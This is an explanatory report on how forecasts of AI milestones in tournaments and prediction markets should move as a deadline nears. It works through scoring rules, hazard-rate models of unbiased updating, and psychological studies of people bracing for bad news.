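# How forecasts of AI milestones change before the deadline: updating and bias in forecasting tournaments

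## How AI milestone tournaments work and what counts as a biased revision

Forecasting tournaments on artificial intelligence collect dated, checkable predictions about what AI systems will be able to do. The organisers write a question about a milestone, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or a medal in a mathematics competition. Participants answer with probabilities and revise them as news comes in. At the deadline, the organisers settle the question by its written rules, which is called resolution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes tournaments, surveys and prediction markets as judgmental methods, as opposed to statistical methods such as extending a trend line. It adds that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously checkable to be of any use.

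*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. With so few resolved questions, it is easy to read too much into their outcomes and into how the probabilities moved beforehand. A probability that falls in the last weeks before a deadline may reflect a bias, or just a sensible adjustment for the little time left for the milestone to happen.

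### Three formats

In a scored tournament, each participant submits forecasts under their own name or username, and the organiser grades them against the outcomes. The forecasting website Metaculus offered prize money in its *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament (2020). To qualify, entrants had to answer every question, including some that would resolve only after the organisers had paid out the prizes. Those answers did not affect the rankings. Other contests stop rewarding updates much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which includes AI questions and has a $10,000 prize pool, ranks entrants on the forecasts standing on 17 January, although they can keep updating all year.

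In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares instead of submitting forecasts. Each share pays a fixed amount if the event happens, so if that amount is one dollar, a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. On Manifold, a site that uses play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* ran to the end of 2025. It would settle as yes if either of two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, acknowledged that an AI had done it. The price in such a market can fall because the same traders changed their minds or because different traders joined.

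A repeated expert panel can separate changes in opinion from changes in membership by surveying the same people again. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of repeating a question after nine months. The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in membership can't explain these rises. However, a panel records opinion only when it is surveyed, so it would miss a drop in the final two weeks before a deadline unless a survey took place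 then.

### Three forms of question

In the simplest type of question, forecasters estimate the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. The organisers of a 421-person survey about AI in 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year. The median forecast was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

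Organisers can also fix the date and ask for a number. Respondents to the same survey predicted the best score any AI would have by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

Organisers can also name an achievement and ask forecasters when it will happen. LEAP's organisers asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028.

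A date forecast implies a series of yes-or-no forecasts with different deadlines. Someone who gives even odds of an event by the end of 2030 has, in effect, answered 50% to "Will it happen by the end of 2030?" But the two forms change differently as time passes without the event. The yes-or-no probability tends to fall because less time remains before the deadline, while the date forecast moves later simply because the early dates have passed.

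### One question from opening to resolution

In an invented example, an organiser asks on 1 January, "Will any AI system score at least 90% on Benchmark X by 31 December?" The rules specify which leaderboard will settle the question. The best score so far is 62%, and a forecaster, Ines, enters a probability of 50%.

On 1 April, after a new model reaches 81%, she revises her forecast to 70%. Over the summer, two more big releases together add only three points, so on 1 September she lowers her forecast to 40%. Nothing happens in the autumn, and on 1 December, with a month to go, she lowers it to 20%. On 31 December, a laboratory posts a score of 91%, and the organiser resolves the question as yes.

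How good were her forecasts? The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome,

(p − outcome)²,

where p is the probability of yes and the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, does.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln p after a yes, ln(1 − p) after a no. Here zero is again perfect, but every other score is negative and there is no floor. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

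| Forecast | Months standing | Brier, if yes | Log, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (1 January) | 3 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% (1 April) | 5 | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 40% (1 September) | 3 | 0.36 | −0.92 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 20% (1 December) | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Average weighted by months | 12 | 0.24 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.82 |

The question resolved as yes, so her April forecast was her best and her last forecast was her worst. If the laboratory had scored 89%, the ranking would have been reversed.

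The bottom row weights each forecast by how long it stood, as described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. By that measure, Ines scored almost the same as if she had forecast 50% in January and left it unchanged. None of her revisions would have counted in a contest that ranked only the forecasts standing in mid-January.

The two scores diverge near zero, where many forecasts are as a question's deadline approaches. If Ines had lowered her forecast to 1% in December, her Brier score for that month would have been 0.98 and her log score −4.6. At 0.1%, her Brier score would have barely changed, to 0.998, but her log score would have dropped to −6.9. Metaculus gives this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a reason for preferring log scores.

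### Error, noise and bias

Ines put 20% on something that happened, so her error, the gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.8. A large error doesn't by itself show that she was biased. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) contains a coin example that helps separate bias from other explanations.

Someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Before they see either toss, the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first toss should move to 50% if it was heads and to zero if it was tails. These moves are large but correct, and over many rounds the revised forecasts average 25%, which is how often two heads come up.

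Now suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. This person forecasts a 36% chance of two heads before any toss, and 60% after a first head. The forecasts are too high on average, and anyone who knew about the mistaken belief could predict the direction of the error, which is what makes it bias. Another forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first of the two, and moves to 50% after heads or zero after tails. This person's forecasts are right on average, but the changes are noise because they have nothing to do with the outcome.

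A forecast can miss because of bias, noise, or a lack of information that nobody had yet, and a single miss looks the same in all three cases. Satopää and colleagues describe separating noise from bias on one event as "difficult, arguably impossible".

Organisers can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. MacKay describes the usual method, which is to sort the forecasts into bins and compare each bin's forecast with the share of its events that came true. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five should happen, and Ines's miss may be one of those. If the warranted probability on 1 December was 40%, a yes was twice as likely as it would have been at 20%, so the outcome doubles the odds that she should have said 40% rather than 20%. That is weak evidence that this forecast was too low, and it doesn't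 show whether her forecasts usually are.

Ten such forecasts would provide stronger evidence. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance, six or more of them will happen less than 1% of the time. But AI milestones may not be independent. One strong new model can push six benchmarks over their thresholds in the same week, and those six misses are then closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

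Forecast errors in a real survey can also go in opposite directions. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 62%, and the result was 82%. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Together, these errors are weak evidence of a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

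Each median in that survey is an aggregate, a single forecast computed from many. Aggregation usually improves accuracy considerably. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If most forecasters are biased in the same direction, their average will be too, so an organiser cannot assume that averaging several hundred forecasts removes the bias.

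### What "pessimistic" means here

In these tournaments, a pessimistic forecast expects less AI progress than the evidence warrants, or expects it later. It gives too low a probability that a milestone will be reached by a deadline, too low a benchmark score, or too late a date. If the organiser words a probability question the other way round ("Will the best score still be below 90%?"), a pessimistic forecast gives too high a probability.

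The Forecasting Research Institute uses "pessimistic" in nearly this sense. It describes superforecasters as more pessimistic than domain experts because they gave lower probabilities to the AI benchmark results that later occurred. That comparison shows only which group expected less progress. To call either group pessimistic in the sense used here, we would also have to judge what the evidence supported at the time.

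In AI forecasting, expecting a milestone soon is close to the opposite of pessimism, whether or not the forecaster would welcome it. Epoch AI notes that three-quarters of participants in the 2025 survey gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Yet half of the participants expected such machines by 2030. On the LEAP panel, by contrast, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

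### Two suspected effects

Late pessimistic drift is a fall in forecast probability near the deadline that is larger than the passing of time and the news justify. An organiser with enough resolved questions could look for this pattern in the data without knowing what the forecasters were thinking.

One possible cause of that pattern is the moment-of-truth effect, in which people's expectations shift, usually towards the worse outcome, because the result is near. The evidence for it comes from outside AI. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations*, a 2024 study of 625 students waiting for exam grades, found that their expectations tended to sink before the grades arrived. Psychologists link this to bracing, or lowering one's hopes to soften a disappointment. *What, Me Worry?* (1998) concerns people about to perform a task, whose confidence in doing well tends to shrink as the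 task gets close. Both papers deal with people's expectations about their own results, whereas someone forecasting a benchmark score is predicting an AI system's result and may have nothing to gain or lose except a place on a leaderboard.

Either effect can occur without the other. Forecasts might drift down too far because people read too much into a quiet month, even if they don't dread the result. The moment-of-truth effect could also push AI forecasts up, because forecasters who fear the milestone would brace for the worst by raising its probability, while those who hope for it would lower theirs. In a crowd with both kinds of forecasters, these shifts could partly cancel out.

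A falling probability is not, on its own, evidence of bias. The coin forecaster who sees tails is right to go from 25% to zero in one step. Ines halved her forecast between September and December, as three of her four remaining months passed without a new model. Her 20% was too low only if an unbiased forecaster with the same information would have given a higher probability on 1 December.

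## Working out how an unbiased forecast should move

We can judge Ines's cut from 40% to 20% by comparing it with how an unbiased forecast would have moved over the same three months without news. That movement depends on what the rules count as success and when success is likely to come. On some questions the forecast would fall steeply, and on others it would stay flat until the last day.

### The martingale property

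Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone 60% and is waiting for a benchmark result, which is as likely to be good as bad. After a good result she would say 80%, and after a bad one 40%. These average to 60%, and they have to. If they averaged 50%, she would already have reason to think 50% was the better number, and she should say so now. In symbols, for a milestone A,

P(A) = P(good) × P(A | good) + P(bad) × P(A | bad),

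where P(A | good) is the probability of A once the good result is in. The left side is today's forecast. The right side is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, each weighted by its chance.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that, for any kind of evidence, the expected next value of an unbiased forecast equals its present value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Many forecasters know the rule by the title of the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) base a statistical test on a stronger form of the rule, that nothing in an unbiased forecast's history predicts its next change on average. Even if the probability has fallen three months running or hasn't moved since January, its expected next change is zero.

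In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) points out that an unbiased forecast's revisions have to balance only on average, and that one direction is typically more likely than the other when the question is whether something will happen by a date. *Martingale Score* (2025), which applies the property to belief changes in language models, therefore goes too far in inferring that a forecast alone should not reveal whether the next revision will go up or down.

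Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving within the year, and that its chance of arriving is the same each month until it does. It has a 7% chance of arriving in January, which would raise the forecast by 40 points to 100%. If it doesn't arrive, which has a 93% chance, the forecast should fall by about 3 points to 57%. Someone who predicts that the forecast will fall would therefore be right 93% of the time, even though the average change is zero.

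### The constant-hazard curve

Those numbers come from a short formula. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the milestone is reached, given that it has not been reached yet. Let T be the deadline and t today's date, so that T − t is the time left. Cut that time into n short steps. The chance that nothing happens in one step is about 1 − λ(T − t)/n, and the chance that nothing happens in any of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches exp(−λ(T − t)). The forecast is the chance that something does happen:

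p(t) = 1 − exp(−λ(T − t)).

With a year to go and a forecast of 60%, exp(−λ) must equal 0.4, so λ is about 0.92 per year. If the forecaster learns nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived, half of the exponent is left after six months, and the forecast should be 1 − 0.4^(1/2), or about 37%. After nine months it should be 1 − 0.4^(1/4), or about 20%, and with one month left about 7%. The fall speeds up, from 23 points in the first half of the year to 37 in the second.

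### Where the early successes go

A slide from 60% to 20% among the questions that are still open can be consistent with a martingale, because questions whose milestones have already been reached are no longer in that group.

Imagine 1,000 independent questions of this kind, all at 60% on 1 January. By 1 July, about 368 have resolved yes and count as 100%. The other 632 stand at 37%. The average over all 1,000 is

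0.368 × 100% + 0.632 × 36.8% = 60%.

By 1 October, 497 questions have resolved yes and the 503 still open have a forecast of 20.5%, so the average across all 1,000 questions is again 60%. No forecast was wrong at any point, but an organiser who charts only the open questions will see their average forecast fall from 60% to 37% to 20%.

The same selection distorts the results when January forecasts are checked against only the questions still open in July. Of those 632 questions, 232 (37%) later resolve yes, so a January forecast of 60% looks far too high. Keeping every question in the average until the end of the year, and counting it at 100% from the day it resolves yes, removes the distortion.

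### When the hazard rises

A constant hazard describes most benchmark milestones poorly. A score has to pass 70% and 80% before reaching 90%, so the chance of crossing 90% in the next month is small at first and grows as the score climbs.

The simplest way to model this is to let the hazard rise in proportion to the time since the question opened. The share of the year's total hazard still to come is then 1 − (t/T)². After six months, three-quarters of it is left, so the forecast should be 1 − 0.4^(3/4), or about 50%. After nine months, seven-sixteenths is left, so the forecast should be about 33%.

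Suppose AI progress is speeding up in this way, but a forecaster uses the constant-hazard curve. They say 37% at six months, when the right answer is 50%, and 20% at nine months, when it is 33%. Both forecasts are too pessimistic by about 13 points. To an observer, this mistake would look just like late pessimistic drift.

Thirteen points is towards the high end, though, because it assumes a hazard that starts from zero on the opening day, which is rather extreme. If the hazard doubles over the year instead, the right figures are 41% and 25%, and the constant-hazard curve is only four or five points too low.

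There is good evidence that AI progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures of capability. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. The three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which uses coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

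But that speed-up may have been a single change of pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for older, non-reasoning models. Progress since that change has been close to linear. A forecaster who still assumes the old pace will be too pessimistic from the first day, which is a different error from letting the forecast drift down late. Within a single year, the better reason to expect a rising hazard is that the score gets closer to the threshold.

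### When nobody knows the hazard

All of this assumed that the forecaster knows how the hazard behaves, but often they don't. A forecast of 60% may be an average over a case where the milestone is easy and a case where it is nearly impossible, perhaps because faulty problems cap benchmark scores at 88%. Each month that passes without the milestone is then evidence for the second case, so the forecast should fall faster than the constant-hazard curve.

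A common way to express such doubt is to give λ a gamma distribution, whose "shape" parameter sets how tightly the values cluster. At shape 1, the density is β exp(−βλ), where β is a constant, so low rates are the most likely but high ones remain possible. For a known λ, the chance of no success by time t is exp(−λt). Averaging this over the distribution gives β/(β + t), which equals 0.4 after one year when β is 2/3.

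If nothing has happened by time t, the chance that nothing happens in the rest of the year is β/(β + 1) divided by β/(β + t), or (β + t)/(β + 1). The forecast is what remains:

p(t) = (1 − t)/(β + 1) = 0.6 × (1 − t),

with t in years. This is a straight line, at 30% after six months and 15% after nine. Behind it, the forecaster's average estimate of the hazard drops from 1.5 a year in January to 0.86 in July. Higher shapes stand for more confidence about the rate. Shape 2 gives 33% and 18%, and very high shapes lead back to 37% and 20%.

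A straight-line decline is so simple that it sometimes gets used where it doesn't apply. *Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, recommends it for events with a constant hazard, so that a forecast loses a quarter of its probability after a quarter of the time. A one-year forecast of 60% would then fall to 45% after three months, but the constant-hazard formula gives 50%.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, found students doing the same subtraction. In their puzzle, a tourist waits for a bus that has a 60% chance of running that night. If it runs, it is equally likely to come in any of six five-minute slots. There are therefore ten equally likely cases, six with a bus and four without. After 15 minutes with no bus, seven cases are left and three of them contain a bus, so the chance that it will still come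 is 3/7, or 43%. Some students instead subtracted ten percentage points per slot, which gives 30%. Others stayed at 60% however long the tourist had waited. Of the 61 students who worked on this puzzle and a matching one about a lost letter, 35 sensed that the overall chance falls, but none got the numbers right.

Practised forecasters may do better than these students did on a puzzle, but either habit would distort an AI forecast. At the half-way mark, the students who subtracted equal slices were 13 points too low and those who never adjusted were 17 points too high. In the bus example, the chance of a bus in the next slot doubles during the wait, from one in ten to one in five, while the chance that any bus comes keeps falling. A forecaster can likewise think a milestone more likely this month than in any earlier month and still lower the forecast that it will happen by the deadline.

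### Scheduled events and year-end scores

Some questions allow success at only one moment, such as "Will an AI system reach the gold-medal standard at the competition on 15 December?" Months without a success before then should not lower the forecast, because success was not yet possible. If the forecast was 60% in January and no news has come since, it should still be 60% on 1 December. A forecaster who mistakenly applied the constant-hazard curve would be below 10% by then.

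A flat line is what to expect on average and without news. With news, forecasts on scheduled events tend to move away from 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, and a practice result is due that would move her to 90% if good and 40% if bad. For the average to stay at 80%, the good result must have a chance of 80%. Favourites therefore climb more often than they fall, and long shots sink more often than they rise. A tournament full of long shots can show mostly falling forecasts even though every question has a fixed date and nobody is biased. (Once the event is over, labs may take their time to report, and their silence becomes evidence too.)

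A question about a year-end best score is formally a deadline question. A record can't go down, so "Will the best score on 31 December be at least 170?" has the same answer as "Will any model reach 170 by 31 December?" It differs from other deadline questions because everyone can see how far the score has risen.

On 9 June 2026, for example, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 162.5, slightly above Epoch AI's trend line. Extended to 31 December, the line reaches 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for a record-setting model released that day. A forecaster using the line would have given roughly even odds of the record reaching 170 by the end of the year. If the record then followed the line, it would stand at 168 in mid-November, and the odds would still be about even. Under the constant-hazard curve, the odds would have fallen to 15% by then, even though progress had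 gone exactly as expected.

Such a forecast should drop when the record falls behind the line. By 1 September, no model in Epoch's data had beaten the June record, and the line had risen to about 165. The shortfall was equal to about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace. But records since September 2024 have added about two points each on average, so a single new model could make up most of it.

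### Releases that arrive in bursts

The next day, 2 September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all announced new models, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). November was busier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from Anthropic on the 9th, from Google on the 10th, 12th and 18th, and from OpenAI on the 17th. In one week Anthropic's new model overtook Google's at the top of a widely used independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

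If only a new model can reach the milestone, nearly all of the hazard falls on release days. Suppose a forecaster expects two big releases in the year, in mid-May and mid-December, each with the same chance of success. For the total chance to be 60%, each release must have a 37% chance, because 1 − 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.6. The forecast should stay at 60% until mid-May, then drop to 37% if the May model fails and stay there until mid-December. On 1 December the constant-hazard curve is at 7%, which is 30 points too low.

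This two-step calculation is simplified. The forecaster should give the December model less than a 37% chance if the May model falls far short, and more if it narrowly misses. Release dates also slip. Rediff reports that OpenAI held back parts of its Astra model for several weeks to build stronger protections, and a delay like that could push a mid-December release past the deadline. If the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance of this, the 37% falls to 28%.

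Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a record on Epoch's index. The gaps between them ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53, so a month without a record gave forecasters little reason to update. Earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had held the lead for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has kept it much beyond three months. A forecaster who used the gaps of 2023 as a guide would react too little to six months without a record in 2026.

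### Drawing the path before judging the forecast

Each path below starts at 60% with a year to go and assumes the question is still open and there has been no other news.

| When success is likely to come | Six months | Nine months | Eleven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| Hazard doubles over the year | 41% | 25% | 9% |
| Hazard rises in proportion to time | 50% | 33% | 14% |
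| Unknown hazard (gamma, shape 1) | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Two equal releases, mid-May and mid-December | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| One scheduled event in mid-December | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With one month left, an unbiased forecast could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. An organiser who wants to call a fall excessive therefore has to choose one or a few paths that an unbiased forecast could follow before looking at the actual forecasts.

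1. Read the resolution rules and mark the dates on which success could count. If there is only one, draw a flat line.
2. If there are many, decide how the hazard spreads over them: evenly, rising, or in lumps at expected releases. Use only what forecasters could have known at the start, and write down the reasons.
3. For each later date, work out r, the share of the hazard still to come. From a starting forecast p₀, the expected forecast is 1 − (1 − p₀)^r. If the hazard itself is in serious doubt, add the straight line from p₀ down to zero.
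4. When important news arrives, ask someone who hasn't seen the tournament's forecasts to estimate the new probability, and redraw the path from there.
5. Plot the actual forecasts last. If they lie among the plausible paths, the fall is no sign of bias. If they lie below all of them, the question belongs in a larger set for statistical testing.

For Ines, p₀ is 40% on 1 September, and three of the four remaining months have passed by 1 December. With a constant hazard, r is a quarter and the expected forecast is 12%. The straight line gives 10%. If the hazard rose in proportion to the time since September, r is seven-sixteenths and the expected forecast is 20%, which is what she entered. So her 20% was too low only if she had reason, on 1 September, to put more than seven-sixteenths of the remaining hazard in December. A laboratory might have scheduled a major release for that month, and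 if the whole 40% depended on that release, she should have stayed at 40%. An organiser who already knows that a laboratory posted 91% on 31 December will find it very easy to believe that Ines had such a reason, which is a good reason to draw the expected path in September.

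## What psychology predicts when the result is near

If forecasts fall below every path that an organiser thinks plausible, one possible cause is bracing, the tendency to become more pessimistic just before learning a result. Psychologists have studied bracing since at least the 1970s, mostly by asking students to predict their own results. Their experiments leave little doubt that people often brace in that situation, but it is much less clear that someone forecasting a benchmark score would do the same.

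### Students waiting for their results

In 1996 James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez published three studies on which much of the later work builds. In the first, college students estimated the starting salary of their first job after graduating, once early in the spring term and again near its end. The University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996) reports that second- and third-year students kept to their estimates, and that only final-year students who were looking for work lowered theirs. The lower estimates were also more accurate. By then these students had probably been to interviews and heard what their classmates were being offered, which would explain the lower estimates without assuming that they were bracing for disappointment.

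The exam study is harder to explain that way. Students predicted their score four times: a few weeks before the exam, just after it, shortly before the grades came back, and while the professor was calling out names and returning the papers. Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd's *Forsaking Optimism* (2006) reports that the first predictions were too high and the next two were more realistic. The last were significantly lower than both the earlier predictions and the actual scores. Students learned nothing about their papers in the less than an hour between the third and fourth predictions, so this last drop was a bias.

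The 2024 study of 625 students in chemistry courses gives a better idea of how large the shift is. Students predicted their grade within half an hour of each exam, and again two to four days later, right before they could see the result. Of 2,695 pairs of predictions, 45% did not change, 43% fell and 12% rose. On average, predictions fell by 2.7 points out of 100. The best predictor of a fall was having scored below the prediction on the previous exam. For every ten points of that shortfall, students lowered their prediction for the next exam by about 1.2 points more.

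Some of that fall may have been sensible, because students can compare answers while they wait. The researchers doubt this, arguing that new information would have moved expectations in both directions. That argument holds only if the first expectations were right on average. If students left the exam overconfident, comparing answers would have lowered their expectations on average.

Waiting for a result isn't always enough to lower people's expectations. *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* (Bennett, 2022) reports two experiments, each with 60 people who gambled on the draw of a card after a 12-second wait. In the first, participants estimated their chance of winning at different moments, and their estimates stayed flat as the draw approached. In the second, they could give up the gamble for a sum slightly below its fair value. Growing pessimism would have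 made that offer more attractive towards the end of the wait, but Bennett found no sign of this.

Bennett notes that other researchers have found declines over waits of 20 to 30 minutes, and a 2013 meta-analysis by Sweeny and Krizan suggested that waits of days or weeks produce larger declines. The card players also differed from the students in that they could work out the odds, since most of the cards lay face up. An AI milestone question is more like the exam in both respects, because the wait is long and the odds can't be calculated.

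### New information or preparation for bad news

Carroll and colleagues sort the explanations into two groups. In the first, people respond to information. They learn more as the result approaches, or think harder about what they already know because they will soon have to answer for their prediction. They may also notice that they are nervous and conclude that things must have gone badly. In the second group, people brace for bad news, to limit their disappointment or because they fear that an optimistic prediction might "jinx" the result.

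For an organiser, it is more useful to distinguish changes that improve a forecast from changes that don't. A forecast should usually become more accurate when the forecaster learns more or thinks harder, but not when they treat their own nervousness as evidence about a benchmark score.

Experimenters can test for bracing by making sure that participants learn nothing relevant while they wait. Carroll and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Taylor and Shepperd told students about an invented medical condition, TAA deficiency, and said that 20% of students test positive for it. Students who expected to take the test put their own chances of testing positive significantly above 20%, and their estimates rose further as time passed. Among students who expected no test, estimates were not significantly above 20% and did not rise.

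Participants who expected the test believed at first that their results would take three or four weeks, and later heard that they would have them in moments. This news gave them no information about what the result would be. Everyone also knew the 20% figure, so their estimates could be compared with a right answer. The pessimism appeared only when the experimenters described the condition as serious.

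Shepperd, Grace and colleagues studied the role of anxiety in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions* (2005). They gave 108 students decaffeinated coffee and a verbal reasoning test. Afterwards they told some students, falsely, that the coffee was highly caffeinated and might make them feel anxious. They also promised some students their scores within moments and others in three days.

Students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated overestimated their scores when the results were three days away, but not when the results were about to arrive. Students who could blame the coffee for their nerves overestimated in both cases. Anxiety therefore seems to cause at least part of the decline in optimism. The experiment doesn't settle which group of explanations is right, because anxious people might be treating their nerves as evidence of a low score or protecting themselves from disappointment.

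The same researchers asked 136 other students whether they had ever lowered a prediction while a professor was handing back exams, and why. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment and 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity. Only 11% mentioned new information.

People's confidence also depends on how easily they can imagine failure. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), asked students to rate their likely success in an exam on an 11-point scale. The average was 8.2 among those asked four weeks ahead and 7.0 among those asked a few minutes before. The last-minute average was 8.2 among students who first listed three ways they might do well, and 8.0 among those who first listed twelve ways they might do badly. The second group probably struggled to think of twelve and took the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely.

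Each of these averages comes from only about a dozen students, so the figures are imprecise. If the effect is real and extends to forecasters, an organiser who demands a long list of reasons why a milestone might be missed could raise the forecasts.

### Whether bracing works

If lower expectations soften bad news, forecasters have a reason to brace for it even if doing so worsens their scores. In *Anticipating One's Troubles*, Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) doubt that lower expectations help. They gave 36 students a fake personality test and led some to expect the best result and others the worst. While they waited, those expecting the worst averaged 0.2 on a mood scale from −12 to 12, and those expecting the best averaged 6.0. Two minutes after everyone received the worst result, the averages were 0.9 and 2.3, too close to tell apart in groups of 13.

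In a second experiment, 39 students all received good news. As in the first, those with low expectations felt worse beforehand and no better afterwards. A survey of students waiting for their midterm grades found the same pattern. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that their two laboratory experiments had little statistical power, and they warn against concluding that expectations never matter after the event.

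*The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010), also a study of exam scores, reports nearly the opposite. Optimistic students felt no better than others just before the results, once the analysis controlled for how well they had done. Afterwards, students who had predicted higher scores felt worse.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The 2024 study tracked students' moods for 12 hours after they saw their grades. In the first hour, students who had lowered their expectations felt better than others after a small disappointment, of up to about 11 points, but not after a bigger one. This benefit was gone by the eighth hour. Golub and colleagues surveyed their midterm students a day after the grades came out, which would have been too late to detect it. Their two-minute result is harder to reconcile with the 2024 study, but they had so few students that they could easily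 have missed a modest effect.

For a tournament, whether people think bracing works may matter more than whether it does. In the 2010 study, students who predicted higher scores also expected to be more disappointed by a poor one, so they had a motive to brace even if the relief wouldn't last. Bracing may also make predictions less accurate. In the 2024 study, students who lowered an expectation by ten points tended to be about one point less accurate in predicting their next exam score.

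### From a student's grade to an AI's score

No known study has tested bracing on AI questions, and none of the experiments above used experienced tournament forecasters. Whether such forecasters would brace on AI questions depends mostly on what they personally stand to gain or lose.

**Self-relevance** is the biggest obstacle. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told students that a billing error affected 25% of them and that those affected would soon receive a $78 bill. Students who were short of money were pessimistic about their own chances of getting the bill, but not about a friend's. A review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd likewise found that the severity of an event and the nearness of feedback mainly change how people judge their own risk, not other people's.

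For *Do People Brace Sensibly?*, Sweeny and Shepperd (2007) gave 77 students a test and told them either that 18% of people fail it or that 82% do. Some students then saw a sealed envelope containing their score, which they could open after one last questionnaire. The others heard that they would not get their results because of a computer fault. All of them estimated the probability that they had failed and the probability that an average student would fail.

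| Average estimate of the chance of failing | No result coming | Result about to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance, when 18% fail | 26% | 42% |
| Average student's chance, when 18% fail | 23% | 27% |
| Own chance, when 82% fail | 53% | 69% |
| Average student's chance, when 82% fail | 64% | 78% |

Expecting a result raised students' estimates of their own risk of failure by about 16 points, whether failure was rare or common. Sweeny and Shepperd conclude from this and two further studies that people brace more for rare misfortunes. But in this experiment, students who expected no result also overestimated their risk when failure was rare and underestimated it when failure was common. This looks more like a general tendency to give estimates near the middle of the scale, plus an equal increase in both cases from expecting a result.

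Forecasting an AI's score is more like judging the average student. Estimates for the average student rose by 4 points when failure was rare, which could easily be chance in groups of about 20. They rose by 14 points when failure was common, bringing them closer to the true 82%. Perhaps students who knew they would soon see a result paid more attention to the figures on the board. If so, a similar shift among AI forecasters would make their forecasts more accurate.

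Some people in an AI tournament are forecasting the results of their own work, like students awaiting a grade. An engineer who spent months helping to train a model may well lower her forecast of its score just before the result, to brace for disappointment. But she may also have seen the model fail an internal test, in which case her late change could be the best-informed update in the tournament.

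Students' early optimism about their grades comes partly from their plans. *Is Optimism Always Best?* (Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd, 2006) gives the example of a student who expects top grades at the start of term because she intends to study every night, then grows less hopeful as her chances to do so run out. Most AI forecasters never have any control over the milestone, so they don't have this reason to become less optimistic as the deadline nears.

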